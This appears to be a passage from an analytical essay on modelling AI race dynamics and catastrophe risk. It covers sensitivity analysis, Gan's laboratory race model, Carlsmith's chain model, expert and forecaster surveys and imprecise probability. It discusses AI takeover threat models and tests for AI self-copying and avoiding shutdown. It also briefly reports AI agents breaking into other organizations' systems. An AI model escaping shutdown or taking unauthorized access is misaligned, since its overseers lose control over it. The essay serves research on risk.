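The safety gap, g, has a larger share than the chance of finishing first, w, because the effect of g on the gain is proportional to w, which averages 0.25, while the effect of w is proportional to g, which averages 0.20. Removing the 10 percent due to interaction requires learning both g and w. Some analysts therefore also report a total index, which *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) defines as an input's own share plus every interaction that involves it. The total index is 55 percent for g and 39 percent for w.

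Like the 63 percent, these shares depend on the ranges. If d could reach 0.10, hurry and the safety gap would each account for 35 percent of the variance.

The variance shares also depend on which result is being analyzed. A developer may care more about whether joining helps at all than about the exact gain. For that yes-or-no result, the safety gap accounts for 32 percent of the variance, the other two inputs for 16 percent each, and interactions for 35 percent. Learning the value of one input removes less uncertainty about this result than about the exact gain, because the sign of the gain usually depends on the other two inputs.

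Tadepalli splits the uncertainty in the same way for a yes-or-no result, whether progress could keep accelerating. Learning how fast AI's efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. Both conditions hold in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Estimating the rate of efficiency progress more precisely is therefore a clear priority for researchers, especially since published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

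In other models, no single factor accounts for most of the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine scenarios, and learning the exact value of any one factor would explain little of the spread in total risk.

An input can account for much of the variance and still not be worth studying, because learning its value may not change the decision. Suppose the developer could learn one input before deciding, and would then join only if the expected gain was positive. Learning the safety gap would raise the developer's expected gain from 0.020 to 0.0245, learning its chance of finishing first would raise it to 0.0225, and learning the harm from hurry would raise it only to 0.0208. The harm from hurry accounts for a sixth of the variance, but the developer would nearly always join regardless of what it learned about that harm.

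### What "pessimistic assumptions" can hide

Supporters of an intervention sometimes say that it still helps under pessimistic assumptions. How strongly this supports the intervention depends on which assumptions they made pessimistic. In the table below, w stays at 0.25.

| Assumptions | Careful system safe | Rival system safe | Harm from hurry | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 60% | 0.03 | +0.02 |
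| Bad odds for everyone, with less harm from hurry | 20% | 15% | 0.0075 | +0.005 |
| Bad odds for everyone, with the same harm from hurry | 20% | 15% | 0.03 | −0.0175 |
| Bad odds, but the original safety gap | 35% | 15% | 0.03 | +0.02 |
| Good odds, but a small safety gap | 95% | 90% | 0.03 | −0.0175 |

In the second row, each developer's chance of building a safe system and the harm from hurry both fall to a quarter of their original values, so the gain from joining does too. Joining still helps, but this is a weak test because dividing every term by the same number cannot make a positive gain negative, however low the chances become.

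If rushing does as much harm as before, the same odds produce a loss. The last row shows the same loss, even though rival systems there are safe 90 percent of the time. The result depends on how the safety gap compares with the harm from rushing, which general pessimism about AI doesn't determine. Someone very pessimistic about everyone's chances can still think a careful developer is much safer than its rivals, while an optimist may think the developers hardly differ.

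As the odds that a system will be safe get worse, the harm from rushing must eventually shrink, because rushing can do little to lower a chance that is already close to zero. But when the odds are only moderately bad, rushing may do more harm, because time for safety work is then more valuable.

In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, for example, when a full-speed race has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, an extra month for everyone lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.017 and the probability of catastrophe by about 1.3 percentage points. When the chance is 75 percent, an extra month lowers the hazard by 0.083 and the probability by about 2.1 points. Losing a month therefore does more damage in the riskier race, even though the chance of safety is only a third as high. Keeping d at 0.03 in the third row might be too generous to the developer.

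A more demanding test would change the inputs that determine the estimate's sign. Setting each one a quarter of the way from the unfavorable end of its range to the favorable end gives w = 0.15, g = 0.10 and d = 0.045. With these values, the estimated gain becomes a loss of 0.03, which is larger than the original gain.

### Inputs that move together

The random draws so far treated the inputs as independent, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption. In one of Ferson's examples, the product of two random quantities with known distributions is above 14 in 6.5 percent of cases if the quantities are independent. If their relationship is unknown, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent. Trying every possible correlation wouldn't reveal this whole range, because correlation describes only one simple kind of relationship.

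The inputs to a model of an AI race may be correlated. A developer with a good chance of finishing first is a more serious threat to its rivals, so it probably makes them hurry more. Caution may also slow a developer down, in which case a larger safety gap means a smaller chance of finishing first. In the two-team extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, a team that credibly promised full safety won a third of its races instead of half.

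The next table keeps the original ranges but links two inputs perfectly, so that one fixes the other. Real links would be looser.

| Link | Average gain | Standard deviation | Draws in which joining helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.043 | 63% |
| A better chance of winning means more hurry | 0.020 | 0.032 | 73% |
| A larger safety gap means a worse chance of winning | 0.007 | 0.022 | 61% |
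| A larger safety gap means a better chance of winning | 0.033 | 0.056 | 65% |

If caution slows the developer down, the average gain falls by two-thirds, while the share of draws in which the developer helps hardly changes. The developer still tends to help, but by less, because it is rarely both much safer than its rivals and likely to win.

The last row might apply if caution attracts talented staff and customers, as Amodei argues. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether caution helps or hurts a developer's chance of winning, even though no single input represents this effect.

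The choice of inputs can also exaggerate the spread of the results. The example draws the gap g directly. Suppose the analyst instead drew the careful developer's chance of safety from 0.6 to 1.0 and its rivals' from 0.4 to 0.8, independently of each other. The average gap would still be 0.2, but the careful developer would be the more dangerous one in one draw in eight, and the standard deviation of the gain would rise from 0.043 to 0.053. Some of that increase is artificial, because the two chances should rise and fall together. If making AI safe turns out to be hard, it will probably be hard for everyone.

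The estimate of a race between the United States and China had the same weakness, because it drew the two countries' arrival dates separately.

A link between two parts of a model sometimes has little effect on the estimate. In Tadepalli's model, the growth of research inputs affects both conditions for accelerating progress, so the two tend to hold or fail together. The efficiency condition holds in 56 percent of draws and the capability condition in 85 percent. If they were independent, both would hold in about 48 percent, close to the 49 percent that Tadepalli found. The analyst still has to check, because the separate ranges don't show whether a link will matter.

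### How Gan's results move

Gan tests the three-laboratory model mostly by changing one input at a time. The table compares the probability of catastrophe in a race with the probability under the best common rule on research.

| Change | Race | Common rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 5.8% | 69 |
| Full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75% | 25% | 3.8% | 21 |
| Prize is a quarter of what is at stake, not half | 49% | 5.8% | 43 |
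| Safety research a quarter less productive | 89% | 7.4% | 82 |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% | 41 |
| Takeoff takes 9 months at full speed, not 18 | 77% | 9.8% | 67 |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 66% | 3.8% | 62 |

A common rule makes the race much safer in every row, so that conclusion is fairly robust within the model. But the size of the benefit varies from 21 to 82 points, and the smallest figure comes from replacing one group's judgment of the starting risk with another's.

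The results for a longer takeoff depend on what else changes. In the last row, Gan keeps the rewards for a head start as they were, and the laboratories respond by racing less hard. Strengthening those rewards until the laboratories again put half their computing power into capability research would bring the risk back to the baseline 75 percent. Both tests assume a 36-month takeoff, but only the first changes the length alone.

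How much of the race comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from laboratories ignoring the danger they create for others, depends on the order in which one removes these two causes, because each strengthens the other. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if one does it first, but only 39 percent if one does it after making each laboratory count all the danger it creates.

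Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. At a starting risk of 25 percent, its average share falls to 44 percent, and ignored danger becomes the larger cause. Anyone choosing between sharing the prize and making companies liable for the harm they cause would want to know which case is closer to the truth.

### When the calibration fails

Gan sets the reward for a head start so that racing laboratories choose to put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no reward achieves this, so the model cannot produce its usual kind of result.

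At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. Without any contest, a laboratory would slow down only if a month's delay lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075, but at 50 percent research, a month's delay lowers it by only 0.0063. Laboratories would stay at 50 percent only if the contest penalized finishing early.

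A takeoff period shorter than about 13 months causes a different failure. Racing through a short, dangerous period reduces the time spent exposed to each level of capability, which partly offsets the safety knowledge lost by hurrying. With a 9-month takeoff, if a laboratory's rivals put 50 percent into research, doing the same is close to its worst choice, and it would do better by either slowing almost to a stop or racing at full speed.

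Such a failure shows that the inputs contradict each other, because laboratories with these incentives, facing this danger, would not behave as the calibration assumes. The laboratories may still race. When Gan keeps the baseline reward for a head start and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, they put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most they can. If real laboratories do put only about half into research when the risk is low, something outside the model must be holding them back. One possibility is revenue from customers, which the model leaves out of the laboratories' payoffs.

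The limits matter because they fall within the range of estimates people hold. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, and forecasts with median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months. The survey figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's risk input should be higher. Still, a reader who thinks that even a full-speed race has only a 10 percent risk can't get an answer by scaling down the results for a 75 percent risk.

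### Testing the structure of a model

All these tests vary the numbers but keep the events and the links between them fixed. Doubt about those events and links is called structural uncertainty. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people disagree about both the numbers and how an AI catastrophe would unfold. It adds that existing work usually deals with this through discussion or several scenarios, without explicit probabilities.

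A model's structure can affect the estimate more than any of its numbers. A 2021 model by Joe Carlsmith divides the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps that must all happen, and multiplies their probabilities. If each step has a 70 percent chance, the risk is about 12 percent. The researcher Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe may be the default, and that several things must go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has a 70 percent chance, the risk is about 88 percent.

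An entrant in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy measured the effect of a smaller change, adding timing to Carlsmith's model. Without timing, the model cannot represent a race between catastrophe and a solution to the alignment problem. The entrant kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration, using dates from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk, then simulated thousands of histories and recorded which came first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, some other catastrophe, or a solution that made AI safe. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

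The probabilities of the steps stayed at their survey averages, so the fall came from the new structure and the dates it required. The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always put the solution a few years after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and the simulation included runs in which it was.

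The result is stronger evidence that the order of events matters than that the risk is 6.7 percent. Some of the risk moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war, that happened before AI could cause one. The simulation also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all danger, but progress may come in stages. The entrant acknowledged that the survey had design errors and that Carlsmith's simpler model avoids some mistakes that a more detailed model can introduce.

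A similar change to the worked example can reverse its answer. Suppose that if the careful developer stays out, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody discovers a method that makes every system safe before anyone finishes the race. Otherwise the example continues as before, with a 60 percent chance of safety if the developer stays out and 62 percent if it joins. Staying out then gives a 72 percent chance of a safe outcome:

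0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

If joining also brings powerful AI forward, the discovery has less time to arrive. Suppose its chance of coming first falls to 25 percent:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.715

Joining now does slightly more harm than good. The two would balance if the chance of the discovery coming first fell by about 3.7 percentage points. Sampling w, g and d could not have shown this, no matter how wide their ranges, because none of them represents a discovery that might come too late.

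## Where the probabilities come from

The worked example assumed that a careful developer's system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a rival's system a 60 percent chance. A real estimate needs a source for such numbers. For familiar risks, such as house fires, the usual source is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. There is no base rate for AI races ending in catastrophe, because no race to build powerful AI has ended yet.

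A record without catastrophes is consistent with a wide range of probabilities, not only zero. To narrow that range, people compare AI with past events, break the path to catastrophe into steps, survey experts, consult practiced forecasters, or rely on the judgment of whoever wrote a scenario.

### Substitutes for a base rate

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some way. The resulting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which events one uses and how one combines them.

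One comparison is with earlier inventions that seemed threatening, none of which has wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff's starting assumption for an unknown rate implies that, after n harmless inventions, the probability that the next one is fatal is 0.5/(n + 1). This probability is about 6 percent after seven harmless inventions and about 0.6 percent after 81, roughly the range Freitas-Groff reports. The result therefore depends on how many past inventions one thinks were threatening.

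Other comparisons differ even more. Measures of how often a newly capable species drives others extinct, such as the loss of large animals after humans arrived, range from 0 to 67 percent. Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons, give at most 0.056 percent. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a different comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure.

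Breaking the path into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect. Carlsmith used a six-step model to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and later raised the estimate to about 10 percent. But this kind of model leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips a step, and people find it hard to judge the probability of a late step while assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.

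In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5 percent in answer to a similar question. The two means are hard to compare because the audience had chosen to attend and its question referred to unimpeded AI development.

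Researchers know how AI systems work, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting disasters, and their answers shift with the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when the question asked about automating all labor instead of doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The survey's published results are also getting old. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not released the new results by October 2025, when it published a defense of its methods.

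*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the researchers' question. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so even 241 similar answers are weak evidence that 10 percent is right.

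Practiced forecasters have track records, which most AI researchers lack. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent, while AI experts put it at 12 percent.

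The track records do not show which group to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even if one group had clearly done better, it might be no better at predicting the rest of the century. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the forecasters' median predictions for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on benchmarks is some reason to take their view of AI progress seriously, but it is not much evidence about whether people would lose control of AI.

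Scenario authors can give a probability for exactly the situation they describe, which few surveys do. But readers can check that number only against the authors' reasoning, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. The AI Futures Project, the source of the 75 percent figure in Gan's model, also campaigns on the issue, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. This does not show that its estimate is biased, since a group that believed the risk was 75 percent would want a delay.

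### What each figure measures

The probabilities that Gan cites rest on different conditions, so they aren't rival estimates of the same thing. The 75 percent figure is conditional on a full-speed takeoff, while Samotsvety's 25 percent and the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent cover futures with and without one. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort.

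The first two figures could both be right. If there were a one-in-three chance of a full-speed takeoff by 2100, and no risk of takeover otherwise, a 75 percent risk of takeover during the takeoff would give 25 percent overall. Gan therefore treats 25 percent as a cautious lower case.

Two newer studies state the conditions behind their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

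Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts rated 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave an average probability of 21.5 percent that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe, and 16.6 percent that competition between developers or states would cause one.

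Individual researchers have given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Whose estimate | Event | By when | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | End of an 18-month takeoff | Full speed | 75% |
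| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | None | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | None | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | None | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | None | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
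| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 10% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
| Irving | Extinction | No date | None | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The Delphi experts gave far higher probabilities of catastrophe than the 2026 panel, which put the chance by 2030 at only 1 percent even with rapid progress. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. The Delphi study would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion as a catastrophe, while the panel's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. The panel's median was 62 percent for an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050.

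In the models of AI races, every developer loses everything it hoped to win if there is a catastrophe. Using the Delphi figure in such a model would mean treating a very expensive accident as the end of the race. The 2 and 10 percent figures fit the models better, although they leave out an AI takeover that kills few people.

The Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its own questions in *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel. It presented a figure of 23 percent as a probability, but the question had asked forecasters to predict other people's judgments. The institute later had to correct the figure.

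### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Differences in wording explain only part of the spread. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it calls an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 looked for the reasons they disagreed. The term "existential catastrophe" covered human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, fewer than a million people would remain for a million years.

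The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

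| | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10% | 25% |
| After | 0.12% | 20% |

Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments made during the project. The groups could summarize each other's positions well, so the institute found it unlikely that misunderstanding or lack of effort explained the gap.

Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the gap either. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close the gap by only about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, on average. The skeptics wanted real demonstrations of such abilities because theoretical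 arguments did not persuade them. The unauthorized access by AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, though breaking into other organizations' systems is not the same as escaping shutdown.

The concerned and skeptical groups disagreed more about the longer term. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

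The two groups gave similar probabilities, 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics, when the question covered a thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics. The skeptics' very low probability of existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on how extreme that event is.

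The institute also found that skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, humans, arrived. One commenter on the study thought it significant that a long argument had not changed the minds of people selected for good predictions. Another pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the evidence cannot come from history.

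The organizers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general. But it shows that eight weeks of informed argument may not produce a number that both sides accept. Someone building a model still has to combine 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5 percent.

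### A chain of uncertain steps

The choice between these averages is central to Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund. It argues that people concerned about AI risk probably greatly overestimate it because they reason with average probabilities and ignore the spread around them.

Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps based on Carlsmith's model. Each probability is conditional on someone having invented AGI and on the earlier steps having happened.

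| Step | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets access to something that lets it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI grows powerful enough to permanently disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
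| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six, multiplied** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **The same risk, asked about directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step is there because the essay covers only AI that escapes human control, not AI that people use to cause a disaster.

Froolow used Monte Carlo sampling instead of multiplying the averages. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the method to study why people have found no sign of alien civilizations. Each run draws a value for each of the six steps from the range of answers and multiplies the six values. The result represents one way the world might be. In more than half of the runs, the risk was below 3 percent, a figure the Future Fund had said would greatly change its plans. The essay's headline estimate, a geometric mean, is 1.6 percent.

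A smaller chain shows why low results are so common. Suppose it has two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. The product is high only when both probabilities are high, so the median is 9 percent, although the mean is 25 percent.

Multiplying the two average probabilities, 50 and 50 percent, gives exactly that mean. Likewise, drawing the probabilities of the survey's six steps independently still gives an arithmetic mean of 18.7 percent. Sampling shows how uneven the risk might be, but it does not lower the mean. The drop from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from reporting a different kind of average.

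### Why expected utility uses the mean

Suppose a race's probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 40 percent. The arithmetic mean of these values is 13.7 percent, the median is 1 percent, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1.6 percent.

In 3,000 such races, a thousand of each kind, about 1 of the first thousand would end in catastrophe, 10 of the second and 400 of the third. That makes 411 out of 3,000, or 13.7 percent, which is the right probability to use in an expected-utility estimate when the kind of race is unknown.

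Using another average can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a safe outcome is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a precaution would remove all the risk but lower the payoff by 0.05. A developer that put the risk at 1.6 percent would refuse the precaution. But it prevents an average loss of 0.137, so taking it would raise the expected payoff by 0.087.

If an analyst has no reason to trust one AI researcher more than another, the survey's mean of 16.2 percent is a better input than its median of 5 percent. The median doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are, but much of the expected harm comes from the possibility that those answers are right.

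The geometric mean is a legitimate way to pool the opinions of people who have looked at much the same evidence, because it reduces the influence of a single very high answer. Samotsvety (2024) used it to combine forecasts of 10, 10, 12 and 40 percent for a third world war and got 15 percent, compared with an arithmetic mean of 18 percent. One could defend Froolow's 1.6 percent as a pooled opinion, but the spread would then describe disagreement among 42 people and would no longer support the claim that most possible worlds are low-risk.

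### When the spread matters

The spread matters when a developer can find out which situation it is in. If the precaution requires giving up 0.05, a developer that knew the risk would take it only when the risk was 40 percent. Its average gain would be (0.40 − 0.05)/3, or about 0.117, compared with 0.087 for always taking the precaution, so the information is worth about 0.03. If the risk were certain to be 13.7 percent, the information would be worth nothing.

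Froolow therefore recommends spending much more on finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk, and suggests that the best early sign is whether the alignment problem turns out to be easy. The recommendation is more convincing than the headline estimate because it does not depend on the choice of average.

Learning the risk can also change the game between developers. In the build-or-pause game where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe rises above 10 percent. Two developers that both used the mean of 13.7 percent would be in a stag hunt, but each would pause only if it was at least 70 percent sure that the other would too. If both learned that the risk was 40 percent, they would need to be only 17 percent sure. If they learned that it was 0.1 or 1 percent, both would build.

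Even without such information, the spread affects which precautions are worth taking. In the example, 97 percent of the expected catastrophes come from the 40 percent case. A developer should therefore choose safety measures mostly by how well they would work if AI turned out to be very dangerous. A measure that works only when alignment is easy would prevent few catastrophes, even if alignment is probably easy.

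Surviving an unknown risk once is also evidence about its size. Suppose developers deploy one system safely and are about to deploy a second with the same risk. The safe deployment makes the 40 percent case less likely, so the mean risk for the second system falls from 13.7 to 9.7 percent.

### Objections to the chain

Froolow's calculation gives mostly low-risk worlds because it assumes that a catastrophe requires several steps. If safety requires several things to go right, the same calculation gives mostly high-risk worlds. If both steps in the two-step example must happen to *prevent* a catastrophe, the four possible risks are 99, 91, 91 and 19 percent, with a median of 91 percent. Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's model, but about the total risk instead of the spread of possible risks.

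Some participants in the adversarial collaboration think this way. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the concerned group's first point when describing its own position was that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The skeptics left this point out when they described the concerned group's position.

Froolow concedes that the result holds only under "quite specific structural assumptions" about which events lead to catastrophe and how, and calls for someone with more expertise in AI risk to study them. He claims only that if the risk really is a series of weighted coin tosses that must all come up heads, low-risk worlds must be common. That is a fair defense of the method, but the 1.6 percent figure is still only as reliable as the series of events it assumes.

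Drawing the steps independently is another weakness, because someone who learned that alignment was very hard would probably also raise their estimate that AI would escape control and gain power. In the two-step example, if both probabilities are always high or always low together, the product is equally likely to be 1 or 81 percent, and its mean rises from 25 to 41 percent. The survey's respondents put the whole risk at 23.2 percent when asked about it directly, compared with 18.7 percent from the chain of steps. The gap could reflect links between the steps, routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, or both. Froolow regards the two figures as roughly consistent.

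Froolow argues that the essay is not a reason to stop worrying, comparing a 1.6 percent risk to a bone marrow donation with the same chance of killing the donor, which would make anyone think hard. Froolow also expects most safety work that was worth funding before to still be worth funding. By the reasoning about means above, the case for that work is stronger than the headline figure implies.

### The numbers almost nobody asks for

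Nearly all these estimates concern the overall level of risk. But in the worked example, whether a careful developer should join the race depended on how much safer its system was than its rivals', how it affected their safety, and how much harm hurrying caused. People who agreed on the overall level of risk could still disagree about all three.

The closest published estimates compare scenarios for the whole world. The AI Futures Project's risk estimate falls from 75 to 40 percent if governments cap the risk each company may take. The 2026 panel's estimate of risk by 2100 rises from 2 to 10 percent if progress is rapid instead of slow. Suppose, as a rough guess, that one developer's participation made rapid progress 2 percentage points more likely and slow progress equally less likely. By the panel's figures, this would add only 0.16 percentage points of risk, far less than the 3 points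 assumed in the worked example. But the panel's figures do not isolate how rushing affects safety work at a given level of capability, which is the harm that the race models emphasize.

Asking forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if the careful developer finishes first, and again if a rival does, can give a misleading estimate of the safety gap even when their answers are correct. Suppose half of all possible races are easy, meaning every developer's system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and half are hard, meaning every system has a 30 percent chance. Caution causes little delay in an easy race, so the careful developer wins 40 percent of the easy races and only 10 percent of the hard ones. Its system is then safe in 78 percent of the races it wins, while its rivals' systems are safe in 54 percent of the races they win. The gap is 24 points, even though all the developers'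 systems are equally likely to be safe in any given race.

Forecasters would instead have to estimate how safe each developer's system would be in the same race. Evidence could come from outside evaluators who ran the same tests on every company's models, but forecasters would still have to judge how a difference in test results translates into a difference in catastrophe probability.

The effects on speed and on rivals' behavior are even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the race without the developer. niplav had to guess how China would behave if the United States did not race. Amodei's evidence that competitors copy good practices comes from recruits and published frameworks, and nobody has converted it into a change in risk. The Delphi experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, but that figure covers the whole competition,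 and the experts were not asked how much of the risk would remain if one company slowed down or left.

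## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be fixed

After eight weeks of argument, concerned forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. A developer that has to act despite this disagreement could choose one probability, or it could use imprecise probability, which means working with a range or set of probabilities where the evidence does not justify a single figure. Philosophers disagree about which approach is rational.

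### One number or a range

A single probability can hide the difference between knowing the odds and having no idea. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another may be biased and has never been tossed. A person who must give one number for the chance of heads will probably say 50 percent for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the alternative of assigning 50 percent to the first coin and a range from 0 to 100 percent to the second. A range also allows a person to turn down both sides of a bet, whereas a single probability always makes at least one side acceptable.

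Ranges also arise when people know the probability of each event but not how the events are linked. If a catastrophe requires two steps that each have a 70 percent chance, the chance of both could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. Choosing a single figure requires an assumption about how the two steps are linked.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that their approach can also represent the difference between the coins. One more toss would barely change the estimate for the first coin but could change the estimate for the second a lot. This reflects how much evidence there is, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin.

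The best-known argument against ranges comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Suppose somebody offers you two bets on rain, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake however likely you think rain is. A person with a single probability of rain never refuses both, because A is worth taking below 60 percent and B is worth taking above 40 percent. But a person whose range runs from 10 to 80 percent could regard each bet as optional and refuse both. Similarly, a developer might turn down one safety project that helps only if alignment is hard, then another that helps only if it is easy, even though doing both was sure to help.

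Elga considers and rejects several solutions. Betting as if the probability were 45 percent, the middle of the range, avoids the mistake but again relies on a single number. Narrowing the range to fit each choice would make people more confident of rain because they had put on a raincoat. Requiring someone to take B because they refused A would make the decision depend on a bet that no longer affects what they can win or lose.

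The argument fails against one rule for ranges, which is to judge each option by its worst expected value. Taken alone, A could have an expected value as low as −$5 and B as low as −$7.50, so a person following this rule would refuse either. But someone who thinks ahead will see that after accepting A they would also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, and so they accept both.

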